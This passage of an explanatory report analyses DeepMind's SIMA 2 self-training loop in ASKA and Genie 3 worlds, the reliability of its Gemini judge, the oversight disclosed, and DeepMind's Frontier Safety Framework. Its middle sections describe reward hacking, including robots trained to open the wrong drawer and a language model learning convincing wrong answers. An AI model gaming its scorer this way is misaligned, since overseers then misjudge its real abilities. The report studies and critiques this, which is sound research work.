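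The paper also does not report repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different results when rerun with different random choices. In the first experiment, the improvement across the whole list of tasks makes a lucky result less likely, but a second run might still have improved more slowly or stalled. Chance could affect the technology tree test more because it follows one long sequence of steps. The team do not report how many times they ran it, so the shelter could be a typical result or the best of several.

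The published results do not show whether the agent lost other abilities while practising in ASKA. SIMA 2's earlier training had already reduced its scores in mathematics and science, and further training on a single game could weaken its skills in others. The team could have checked for this by retesting the trained agent in Valheim and the other training games. A small loss might not matter to someone who wants an ASKA companion, but losses could accumulate in an agent meant to keep learning new games.

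Finally, the team did not compare the loop with additional human recordings. They could have trained one copy of SIMA 2 on 100 hours of people playing ASKA and let another practise there for 100 hours. If the recordings had produced the better agent, the loop's main advantage would be saving human work, but better results from practice would show that the loop can also teach skills that recordings of the same length do not.

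## The loop in Genie 3 worlds, and how researchers read the result

The SIMA Team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3. This time they kept some worlds and tasks out of practice, so they could measure whether practice in one kind of place helped in another, which the ASKA experiments had left open. After the agent practised in urban scenes, its scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes.

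### Practice in cities, tests in nature

Before this experiment, SIMA 2 could already walk to landmarks in generated worlds. Marino also showed reporters the agent finding benches, trees and butterflies in these worlds, according to TechCrunch's *Google’s SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*. The loop therefore had some successful attempts to build on.

The team divided a set of Genie 3 worlds and tasks into an urban half for practice and a natural half for testing. In most tasks, the agent had to find something and go to it. One practice task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom. These tasks suit Genie 3, where an agent can do little besides move around.

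The agent practised on the urban tasks, with the Gemini reward model scoring its attempts. *SIMA 2* reports that scores then rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also did better than the initial one on most of the natural tasks.

The meaning of a 25-point gain depends on the starting score. A rise from 35 to 60 crosses the success threshold of 50, while a rise from 10 to 35 is still a failure and may only mean that the agent now walks in roughly the right direction.

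The improvement on the natural tasks matters more, but a majority alone is weak evidence. If practice had no effect and each task's score was as likely to rise as to fall, at least 7 of 10 test tasks would rise by luck about 17 percent of the time, and at least 14 of 20 about 6 percent of the time. Large gains would be more convincing, but the team reports the 25-point figure only for the practice tasks.

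If the gains are real, they have several possible explanations. The agent may have become better at searching a realistic scene, for example by looking behind obstacles before walking on. This possibility is the most interesting because the skill would help in any realistic environment. The agent may also have got used to features of Genie 3 itself, such as how far the view turns when the mouse moves. That would help in every Genie 3 world but perhaps nowhere else.

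A third possibility is that the agent learned what the reward model scores highly. The scoring guide deducts points for unnecessary actions, so an agent that walks straight to its target and then stands still would score higher in both forests and streets, even if it was no better at finding things.

Testing the agent in new Genie 3 worlds with the same reward model cannot show which of these explanations is right. The team could have tested it in a realistic game or in another company's world model, with people judging the videos. Better results there would suggest a general skill in searching and navigating.

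### Who set the tasks

TechCrunch reports that when the team puts SIMA 2 into a new environment, it asks another Gemini model to create tasks and a separate reward model to score the agent's attempts. Some press accounts are less precise and give the impression that the agent invented its own goals in Genie 3 worlds. The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* describes SIMA 2 creating its own training data and evaluating its own performance, "all autonomously", and adds that DeepMind also tested this ability with Genie 3.

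The technical report describes such a task setter only for ASKA. For Genie 3, it describes a prepared set of tasks followed by three steps: generating attempts, scoring them and training on them. This setup is closer to the first ASKA experiment, which had no task setter.

*SIMA 2* describes no case in which a model chose new tasks while the agent was practising in a generated world, but two passages leave some room for doubt. The Genie 3 section refers back to the self-improvement algorithm used in ASKA, which the team had run both with and without the task setter. Another passage lists the task setter, agent, reward model and world model together as parts of the process the team demonstrate, though this list may combine the two sets of experiments. The team also do not identify who or what wrote the Genie 3 tasks, so Gemini may have written them in advance.

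A prepared list let the team compare the agent's performance on the same tasks before and after training. It may also have been easier to arrange. An instruction to find a lollipop makes sense only in a world that contains one, so the choice of task depends on what Genie 3 has generated. The choice of worlds therefore determines much of what the agent can learn.

The team do not describe using the agent's results to choose which worlds Genie 3 generated next, although POET had done this with its obstacle courses. If the SIMA agent often got lost indoors, for instance, a similar system would use Genie 3 to generate more buildings of suitable difficulty.

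Even in the full ASKA loop, other Gemini models chose the agent's goals and graded its work, so calling this one system that teaches itself is reasonable only if the system includes those models. SiliconANGLE also overstated the effect of training when it concluded that the agent "won't make the same mistake twice". Training makes repeating a mistake less likely, and some scores did not rise even on the practice tasks.

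### How DeepMind interpreted the result

The SIMA Team call the experiment "the first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a universal world model. They connect it to Clune's 2019 proposal for a neural network that could generate any learning environment, and write that Genie has achieved this goal. Clune is on the SIMA 2 team and also worked on Genie 2.

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller and Dreamer 4 had already trained inside learned worlds. Each of those worlds imitated one game, but Genie 3 can produce a different world from each prompt. The new step was to train an agent across a range of generated worlds and test it in worlds of a different kind.

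A written prompt can describe far more worlds than POET could build from its list of stumps and gaps, but the agent can practise only the few kinds of action that Genie 3 simulates, so "universal" is too strong a word for Genie 3.

In the abstract of *SIMA 2*, the researchers write that they "demonstrate a capacity for open-ended self-improvement". Their claim after presenting the Genie 3 results is more cautious and fits the experiment better. There they write that the results provide "initial evidence" that such techniques may produce an open-ended process.

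When DeepMind announced *SIMA 2*, it called the agent "a significant step in the direction of" artificial general intelligence (AGI) and training in Genie worlds "a major milestone". According to TechCrunch, DeepMind uses AGI to mean a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, learn new skills and generalise what it knows. An agent that does better in forests after practising in cities has made some progress on learning and generalising. The experiment adds little evidence that it can do a wide range of tasks, because nearly all the tasks were of one type.

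### Reactions from outside DeepMind

The first reactions came before the technical report, and the announcement mentioned training in Genie worlds in only one sentence, without scores. These reactions therefore reflect outsiders' opinions of the agent as a whole more than their opinions of this experiment.

Togelius found SIMA 2 interesting because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded, NYU Tandon reports. His remark that it is difficult to play in real time from the picture alone also applies to Genie 3, where the agent has only the picture to work from. Moving around is easier, though, because Genie 3 uses familiar keyboard controls, so the agent could apply habits from its training games. Success in a world with unusual controls would be stronger evidence of general ability.

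Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was more enthusiastic. He called video games "the perfect proving ground for AI agents and reasoning" and told SiliconANGLE that the question now was when SIMA would surpass people at solving problems. The Genie 3 experiment provides little evidence on that question, because finding a lollipop in a shop takes some understanding of where sweets are likely to be but not much planning.

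The newsletter Decoding Science drew a very strong conclusion from the Genie 3 result, calling the combination of a self-improving agent and a world model the first working proof of concept of open-ended learning. It imagined an agent that never stops improving in a world where there is always more to learn. Genie 3 could provide a very large number of scenes, but the experiment did not test whether the agent would keep learning from them.

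Photorealistic worlds also raised hopes for robots, because they look more like a robot's camera view than cartoonish games do. The SIMA Team suggest that an agent trained in simulation might eventually control a real robot through a keyboard and mouse. SiliconANGLE went further, writing that the agent's skills could "easily be applied" in a factory or warehouse. But Besse told TechCrunch that DeepMind had trained its robotics models differently and separately from SIMA, and the team would not give a timeline for using SIMA 2 in robots.

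Later work suggests what it would take to transfer skills from simulation to real robots. The company World Labs reports in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) that policies trained entirely in simulation transferred directly to a variety of robots and tasks. Its method combines generated environments with a simulation designed to match how real objects behave when a robot handles them. The SIMA experiment mainly involved walking and looking, so it tested a much smaller part of what a robot has to do.

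### Was the process open-ended?

The definition by Hughes and colleagues requires both novelty and learnability. Applying it to the Genie 3 experiment means imagining an observer who watches each version of the agent attempt the urban tasks and predicts how later versions will behave.

The process could easily meet the learnability condition, because each version the observer studies would help her predict later ones. For example, after seeing the agent learn to search one shop systematically, she might correctly expect the next version to do the same in another shop.

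Novelty is harder to sustain on a fixed list of tasks. If the agent learns to walk straight to every target, further practice changes it little. Once it stops changing altogether, a version from round 200 is no harder to predict than one from round 100, and the novelty condition is not met. The process might still count as open-ended over a shorter period, as AdA did for about a month of training, but the SIMA Team do not report how long the agent kept improving, so we can't estimate that period.

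More worlds would not automatically solve this. An endless series of random streets would look different, but the agent would be doing the same thing in all of them and would soon have little new to learn. The system would need to keep finding tasks that require something new but that the agent can learn with what it already knows. The ASKA task setter came closer to this when it gave the agent more practice in its weak skills. Combining such a task setter with a supply of new worlds would test open-ended learning more directly than the team's experiment did.

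### What learned and what stayed fixed

The Genie 3 experiment clearly involved practice. It also used model-generated training material to an unusual degree. Genie 3 produced the pictures, the agent chose the actions, and Gemini supplied the scores. Whether the experiment was also recursive self-improvement depends on which parts of the system improved.

The technical report describes training for only one part of the system:

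| Part | Role with Genie 3 | Did it change during the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Attempts the tasks | Yes, it trains on its scored attempts |
| Task setter | No documented role | In ASKA, its choices changed with the agent's scores, but the team report no training for it |
| Reward model | Scores the videos | No reported change |
| World model | Generates what the agent sees | No reported change |
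| Training procedure | Turns scored attempts into a new version of the agent | No reported change |

The task setter can change its behaviour without improving. Similarly, a teacher who assigns more fractions after seeing a pupil's test results has adapted the lesson, but has not necessarily become a better teacher. To demonstrate improvement, the team would have had to show that the task setter became better at choosing useful tasks.

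The team improved the reward model once, by adjusting its scoring guide before the experiments, but the agent's later progress did not feed into it. DeepMind has since introduced a new world model, which *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents as the next generation of its simulations. A better world model could make later practice more useful, but it would count towards recursive self-improvement only if the agents had helped to build it.

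### Practice or recursive self-improvement?

The loop can reasonably be called an early form of recursive self-improvement, because the agent produces its own training data and a better agent can produce better data. In the candy store, an early version might never get past the entrance. A later one might reach the shelves at the back and sometimes find the lollipop, giving the next version successful attempts to learn from. The announcement of *SIMA 2* makes this connection in describing how the agent's experience can train "the next, even more capable version".

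DeepMind's wider system strengthens the case. The agent, the task setter and the reward model are all based on Gemini, so a better Gemini model could improve all three. The SIMA Team also expect a "virtuous cycle" in which better world models and better agents improve each other. If experience from SIMA went into training the next Gemini or Genie, and those models then trained a better SIMA, much of the cycle would need no new human demonstrations. The team do not report doing this.

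The case for calling the result practice under a fixed teacher is that the agent got better at the exercises while everything that taught it stayed the same. Better agents also collect better data in ordinary reinforcement learning. An Atari agent that survives longer sees later parts of the game and can learn from them, but few people would say that it has improved its own learning method. A fixed reward model also limits how much the agent can improve. If it gives good and excellent attempts the same score, its scores can't train the agent to go from good to excellent.

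A simple model shows the difference. Let $s_k$ be the agent's average score after round $k$, $c$ the highest score it can reach with this teacher, and $\eta_k$ the share of the remaining gap that it closes in the next round:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \eta_k\,(c - s_k).$$

In ordinary practice, $\eta_k$ and $c$ stay the same. With a starting score of 40, a limit of $c = 90$ and $\eta_k = 0.3$, the agent reaches 55, then 65.5, then about 73. In recursive self-improvement, the agent's progress would raise $\eta_k$, so that it learned faster, or raise $c$, so that it could reach a higher score. If $\eta_k$ rose from 0.3 to 0.4 and then 0.5, the scores would be 55, 69 and 79.5.

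The gains get smaller in both examples because the agent has less left to learn as it approaches the limit, so slowing progress does not rule out recursive self-improvement. Testing for it requires measuring how efficiently the agent learns.

The trained agent scored higher than the initial agent in the natural worlds, which shows that skills carried over. The test did not measure whether the trained agent had become a faster learner, because neither agent practised in those worlds as part of it. Someone who has played a lot of tennis may similarly start badminton at a higher level without improving any faster after that.

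On this evidence, "practice" is the better description. The agent got better at collecting useful attempts, which is one part of improving itself, but the team did not show that this made later rounds of training more effective.

Researchers could test whether the trained agent learns faster than the initial agent by giving both equal practice in an unfamiliar game where they start with similar scores, using the same tasks, reward model and training procedure. Repeating the comparison over several generations of agents would show whether any gain in learning speed continued.

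## How far an automated judge can be trusted to score the agent

Most of the evidence that SIMA 2 improved through practice comes from scores given by a Gemini model, and the agent also trained on those scores. If this judge scores some failures as successes, the agent can learn to repeat those failures while its scores keep rising. The SIMA Team have not published the judge's error rate, but researchers have measured error rates for similar judges, mostly in robotics.

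### From a video to a score

The simplest way to get a reward from a vision-language model is to measure how well a picture matches a sentence. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, did this at DeepMind with CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and their captions. One part of CLIP turns the current frame $o$ into a list of numbers $f(o)$, and another turns the instruction $l$ into a list $g(l)$. The product of the two lists is large when picture and text match. The judge then compares the instruction with a set of alternatives $l'$:

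$$p = \frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)}.$$

The sum includes the instruction itself, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. The agent receives a reward of 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents this way in Playhouse, later one of SIMA's research environments, and on an emulated Android phone. The agents' true success rose with the judged reward, though a steady gap remained between the two. Judges ranged from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones were more accurate and produced better agents. Wording the goal as a description of the finished state, such as "a screenshot of the app", worked better than wording it as a command to open the app, perhaps because captions describe pictures.

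In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked models to compare images instead of scoring them. Gemini Pro or GPT-4V described two images from the agent's practice and chose the one closer to the goal. A separate network learned a reward from these choices. On seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and folding a cloth, the method beat every other automatic method tested. On six of them, it matched or surpassed training on comparisons derived from the true reward. Training on direct scores worked less well. In the drawer task, most of the scores were probably 0, so the network learned to always predict 0. The models made more mistakes in their comparisons when the two images showed similar progress.

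Newer judges usually look at a whole video. A program sends selected frames to a model with the instruction and a question, then extracts a verdict or a number from the model's answer. *WorldGym* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge robot attempts inside a world model, asking it to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no. An earlier version that showed GPT-4o only the first and last frames was much less accurate. Because the video was blurry, the prompt also told GPT-4o to ignore the identity of objects where necessary, so a robot that put the wrong object in the basket could pass. This is reasonable for poor video, but an agent trained on such verdicts would have little reason to pick the right object.

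### How the SIMA Team calibrated their judge

SIMA 2's judge scores attempts using a rubric that covers both completion and directness. To calibrate and test the judge, the team collected two kinds of human judgement on recorded play: whether an attempt had succeeded, and which of two attempts at the same task was better. *SIMA 2* explains that the team adjusted the judge's prompt to bring its scores into line with such comparisons on a small set of attempts. The team has not published the size of the set or the level of agreement.

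Comparisons can show whether a judge ranks attempts in the right order, but they reveal little about whether it separates successes from failures correctly. Suppose two attempts to put out a campfire both fail, and people prefer the one that reached the fire. Scores of 45 and 20 would match that preference, and so would 55 and 30, but the threshold for success is 50, so the second pair passes a failed attempt. To find out how often this happens, the team would need the judge's false-positive rate (the share of failures it accepts) and its true-positive rate (the share of successes it accepts). They could have estimated both from people's verdicts on success, but the report gives neither.

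### Why errors matter most for new skills

The effect of a judge's errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of true successes and 10 percent of failures, and the agent trains only on accepted attempts. If $s$ is the agent's true success rate, $a$ the true-positive rate and $b$ the false-positive rate, the share of real successes in the training data is

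$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}.$$

For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| True success rate | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of kept data that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. But when the agent succeeds at only 5 percent of its attempts, the judge reports a success rate of 14 percent, and two thirds of the attempts the agent learns from are failures. The judge's errors therefore do the most damage to the newest and hardest skills. SIMA 2's full loop is vulnerable to this problem because the task setter directs practice towards whatever the agent does badly.

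Making the judge stricter helps much more than making it more generous. In the bottom row, cutting the false-positive rate to 1 percent raises the real share from 32 to 83 percent, while accepting every true success raises it only to 34 percent. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model's direct yes-or-no verdicts on robot videos were too optimistic. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

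Making a judge stricter can cause it to reject more real successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to rewrite the judge's instruction until the judge made fewer mistakes on three demonstrations. In a task where a robot moves a can, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1 percent to zero, but the true-positive rate fell from 100 to 68.8 percent. These rates come from clips of the demonstrations used for the tuning, so they may be worse on new attempts. An agent that can easily make many attempts can usually tolerate losing about a third of its successes, but the loss matters more when it has only one or two to learn from.

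### Reward hacking

Automated judges make the same mistakes repeatedly, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so the agent learns to do what the judge scores highly instead of the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, an agent sent to a rain collector in ASKA might stop beside a barrel that looks like one. If the judge scores this as a success, the agent will learn to walk to barrels. Random mistakes would mostly just slow the agent's learning, because they wouldn't reward one kind of failure more than another.

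Automated judges of robot videos tend to score too generously. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, mentions a vision-language model that passed 61 of 101 failed robot runs. *Position* (2026) attributes this tendency to training data with many examples of successful behaviour and very few failures. Giving such judges videos of real robot failures as examples reduced the most damaging false positives.

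*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot videos whose scores people had checked. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.90 levels on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The paper's own model, which is much smaller, did best at 0.67. It was trained partly on successful videos paired with the wrong instruction, so it had to learn to check whether the robot had done what it was told. The SIMA Team do not identify the Gemini model they used as a judge, and later models may be more accurate than those in this test.

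They then let a real robot learn two tasks from three sources of reward, and tested each resulting policy 20 times:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

An agent can therefore learn real skills from an automated judge, and it learns more from a better one. The rise from 5 to 10 percent, however, is only one extra success in 20 trials. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it. *S3Gym* (2026) found no such link when language models judged their own play in games such as Tetris and chess. The correlation between the accuracy of their judgements and their later improvement was −0.23. A good judge is not enough, because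 the agent also has to turn feedback into better play.

In the worst cases, the judge's scores don't track true success at all. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg using only a vision-language model's verdicts. The judged reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often marked the task as complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

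### When real progress hides the problem

Reward hacking is harder to notice when the agent also gets better at the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer to score its attempts. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. Training instead on the simulator's record of whether the drawer was open raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, up from 8.3 percent before training.

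Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of reinforcement learning in which training favours high scores but penalises moving far from the original policy. Let $P(c)$ be the probability of an outcome $c$, $r$ the judge's score, and $\kappa$ the strength of the training. At the start,

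$$\frac{d\ln P(c)}{d\kappa} = \mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].$$

Training makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes therefore had an advantage of 0.32 and wrong-drawer failures one of 0.29, so training increased both. Wrong-drawer failures can increase even when the judge scores them below successes, because it only has to score them above attempts that do nothing useful.

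This gives researchers a test they can run before training. They label the untrained policy's attempts and check whether the judge scores any type of failure above the attempts it could replace. The test matched the outcome in all nine of the paper's studies, and in seven the prediction was made in advance. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The researchers predicted which arrangement would cause trouble, and training with that arrangement raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 percent.

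SIMA 2's practice tasks resemble these, since many require the agent to go to a particular object or open a particular menu. An agent that reaches the wrong building makes more visible progress than one that wanders in circles. It is unknown whether Gemini scored such attempts too highly.

Separate evidence comes from a text experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), in which a language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the ones it preferred. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, but accuracy against an answer key withheld from both judging and training stayed near 20 percent, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

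Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could show its working and got most answers right, the gap was much smaller, in line with the filtering example. A judge also cannot overstate the success rate by more than the share of attempts that fail.

When models from three different companies all had to approve an answer, they still passed 55 percent of the wrong ones. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut its false-positive rate from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. A video judge could perhaps describe what happened before it receives the instruction, but Zhou tested only text.

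### The same judge trained and graded the agent

The gains on the fixed list of ASKA tasks and in the Genie 3 worlds are scores from SIMA 2's own reward model, so the measurement is circular. A score can rise because the agent plays better, because the judge scores some behaviour too highly, or both, and the published curves would look the same in each case. The tests in natural landscapes used the same judge and have the same problem. In a generated world, the agent could also exploit errors in the world model, and the judge would have only the resulting video to score.

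The comparison with experienced players has a further problem. The rubric rewards directness as well as completion, so an agent can outscore a player who completes more tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that a failed attempt is worth 20 points and a completed one is worth 60 plus up to 40 for directness. A skilled player who completes 95 percent of the tasks but looks around on the way might get 75 points for each completed task, for an average of about 72 across all attempts. A trained agent that completes only 85 percent but wastes almost no movement might get 96 points for each completed task, for an average of about 85.

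$$\text{Player: } 0.95\times 75+0.05\times 20\approx 72 \qquad \text{Agent: } 0.85\times 96+0.15\times 20\approx 85$$

The agent scores 13 points higher than people even though it fails three times as often, and the judge has applied the rubric correctly to every video. The real weights are unpublished, so the size of this effect in ASKA is unknown. Separate figures for completion and directness would show whether the agent completes more tasks than people or only completes them more directly.

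### Evidence that does not depend on the judge

The best evidence that the agent improved is that it built a shelter in ASKA's technology-tree test, which did not depend on the judge, so Gemini's scores must have been accurate enough to teach some useful skills.

That does not show how accurate they were. In the drawer experiment, a flawed judge also produced real progress, along with a new bad habit. The test also followed only the second ASKA experiment, so it cannot confirm the scores on the fixed list or in Genie 3. For those, *SIMA 2* has pictures of the agent reaching a rain collector and putting out a campfire, which show that it could do each at least once.

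The most direct check would be to have people judge a random sample of attempts by the first and last generations of the agent, without knowing which generation made each attempt or what score Gemini gave it. The team already had five people rate each video in its human-judged tests. If Gemini accepted 10 percent of 200 attempts that people judged to be failures, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. A clear rise in this false-positive rate from the first generation to the last would be strong evidence of reward hacking.

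In ASKA, the team also had automatic tests that look for text on the screen, and had used them to measure SIMA 2 before it practised there. Running the same tests on the improved agent would serve the same purpose as Zhou's answer key. SIMA 2 had trained on similar checks in other games, so people would still need to review some of the videos. The team could also train a second copy of the agent on those programmed checks, as Luo and colleagues did with their simulator. If both copies improved equally on tasks judged by people, Gemini's errors probably did little harm.

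Genie 3 worlds have no game state, so programmed tests cannot work there. The fix that worked for Luo and colleagues is not possible either. They returned every object the instruction had not named to its starting place and rendered the scene again before scoring it. For the forests and city streets, people would have to do the checking by watching the videos.

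## Human oversight of the loop: what was disclosed

People can oversee a self-improving agent by choosing what it practises, watching it learn, and deciding who may use the result. DeepMind has described in some detail how people set up SIMA 2's practice. It has published almost nothing about whether anyone supervised that practice, and only a short statement about access to the agent.

### Choosing what the agent may practise

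Human oversight began with the choice of games. For SIMA 1, the team agreed on behavioural "red-lines" with DeepMind's ethics and safety staff and rejected games whose content crossed them. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* explains that the team avoided several violent games that were scientifically interesting. They worried that an agent could learn harmful behaviour from such games or absorb stereotypes from the way games portray people. They did not publish the red-lines, but they accepted Teardown, in which the player carries out heists and tries not to set off alarms.

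An independent committee also approved how DeepMind collected its recordings, including what it paid the players. This review protected the players but did not affect what the agent would later practise.

When a model sets the tasks, approving a game gives people less control over what the agent is told to do, because the game may allow actions that nobody considered. For example, if a building game includes a demolition tool, the model could tell the agent to knock down a house that villagers live in. The main control over this is the task setter's prompt, but the prompt described in *SIMA 2* named only broad kinds of skill, and Gemini wrote the actual instructions.

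Generated worlds are harder to approve in advance than licensed games, which a reviewer can play before the agent does. Genie 3 produces each scene as the agent moves through it, so even if a reviewer checks the prompt and tries a few sessions, the agent may still see something that none of those sessions contained.

Checking the task setter's instructions would be fairly easy, since each is only a few words long. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 instructions chosen at random and finds nothing objectionable. If 1 percent of all the instructions were objectionable, the chance of such a clean sample would be only about 5 percent:

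$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

At ten seconds per instruction, the review would take 50 minutes. It could miss a very rare but serious problem, so a team might also want an automatic filter that blocks certain instructions before the agent receives them. The SIMA Team describe neither a review nor a filter.

### Watching the agent while it learns

The published accounts place nearly all human involvement before or after the agent's practice:

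| Stage | What people did |
|---|---|
| Before practice | Chose ASKA and the Genie 3 worlds |
| | Wrote the task list for the first ASKA experiment and the task setter's prompt for the second |
| | Compared recorded attempts, which the team used to adjust the judge's rubric |
| During practice | No role described |
| After practice | Told the agent what to do at each stage of the final ASKA test |

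DeepMind claimed in its announcement of *SIMA 2* that the agent improved without human demonstrations or intervention, but this describes only the middle stage. The claim also doesn't establish whether anyone could have intervened, since a training loop can run by itself while people watch a sample of attempts and stop it if something goes wrong. DeepMind presents the lack of intervention as an achievement because it saves human work. For oversight, it matters more whether people could see what was happening and stop it.

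Someone must have started the training and decided when to end it, but the SIMA Team do not explain how they made that decision. For instance, they do not say whether they had planned to end the first ASKA experiment once the agent's average score passed that of experienced players.

A stopping rule would state in advance what should halt the training. One rule could pause training whenever Gemini's scores keep rising but people who watch the videos see no improvement, which would catch some of the judge's errors. Another could pause it if the agent gets worse at following instructions in its earlier games. Such rules work only if somebody measures these things during training. A live dashboard, like the one in a 2026 Minecraft run, could help people notice problems early if it shows more than the judge's scores.

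The SIMA project already had a suitable test of whether people can redirect the agent. In some of SIMA 1's research environments, the team gave the agent one goal, then interrupted with another to check whether it switched. In other tests, the agent failed as soon as it touched the wrong object, even if it went on to complete the task.

The SIMA Team do not report repeating the interruption test after the agent's self-improvement in ASKA. The test would have been informative because the judge rewarded the agent for finishing tasks directly. Practice might have made the agent slower to abandon a task when the user changed their mind, or it might have made no difference.

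Neither the technical report nor the announcement contains a safety evaluation of the loop or mentions a model card, the short document in which developers usually describe a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. DeepMind may have published a card separately, and it may have evaluated the loop or reviewed its tasks internally, but neither document describes such checks.

### Who may use the result

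DeepMind wanted feedback from the academics and game developers in its limited research preview, partly to better understand the risks and how to reduce them. A small release limits the harm from an unexpected fault and makes the agent easier to withdraw.

DeepMind does not state how many people have access to the preview, what they agreed to, or whether they can run the self-improvement loop themselves. The last point matters because a tester who can only give the agent instructions has much less influence over it than one who can write a new task-setting prompt and continue its training.

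Both SIMA 2 publications include nearly the same statement on responsibility. In it, DeepMind says that its commitment to responsible development applies particularly to the agent's ability to improve itself, and that the SIMA Team worked with the company's Responsible Development and Innovation Team. The statement does not explain what that team examined, what it recommended or whether it could have stopped the project. None of the measures mentioned is specific to self-improvement.

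The 2024 report was more informative. It named particular risks, including deliberate misuse of future versions, and listed measures against them. These included keeping SIMA in a controlled, closed environment "for now" and continuously evaluating the agent's safety, though the team did not describe those evaluations or give their results. The team gave a less specific account of risks for the more capable successor, which, unlike SIMA 1, could practise by itself.

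### DeepMind's thresholds for AI research

Google DeepMind also has a company-wide policy for severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. It defines critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.0 (2025), which was in force when DeepMind announced SIMA 2, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and includes a tentative section on models that might undermine human control.

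AI research is on the list because a model that greatly speeds it up could leave society too little time to adapt to the systems that follow. Someone who stole such a model could also use it to build more dangerous ones. The framework has two thresholds for this risk:

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
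| Automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights against theft. Level 3 may include measures that stop one person from getting access alone, and level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger protection of data centres.

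If a model reaches either threshold, DeepMind must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an appropriate level. An internal body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model or uses it internally on a large scale. Further development requires adequate security but no safety case, so DeepMind could keep training the model while preparing one.

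Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and kept both thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaces the tentative section with a firmer rule about stealth and situational awareness. The rule applies when a model understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. The company must then periodically reassess the risk, including the risk from internal use. Once a model has reached a relevant threshold, the new version also requires approval before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research.

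In July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* still listed version 3.1 as the newest. The company may have revised the framework since, because its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "loss of control", a category that version 3.1 does not use. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April update as an improvement overall, but criticises its thin governance section and its continued reliance on DeepMind's own judgement.

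### Would a game agent come under the framework?

SIMA 2 was almost certainly far below both thresholds for AI research. It can put out a campfire or navigate a menu in a game, but improving AI requires devising experiments, writing training code and interpreting results. Its training had made it slightly worse at coding than the Flash-Lite model it was built from.

It is less clear whether DeepMind had to assess SIMA 2 at all. The 2025 version requires an assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model outside Google, and again when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities". Ordinary Flash-Lite could hardly play the training games, so on a literal reading, playing them well is a new capability. The rule would then require a new assessment if DeepMind counted Flash-Lite as a frontier model and SIMA 2 as a version of it. The SIMA Team do not say which generation of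 Flash-Lite they used or whether the company made such an assessment.

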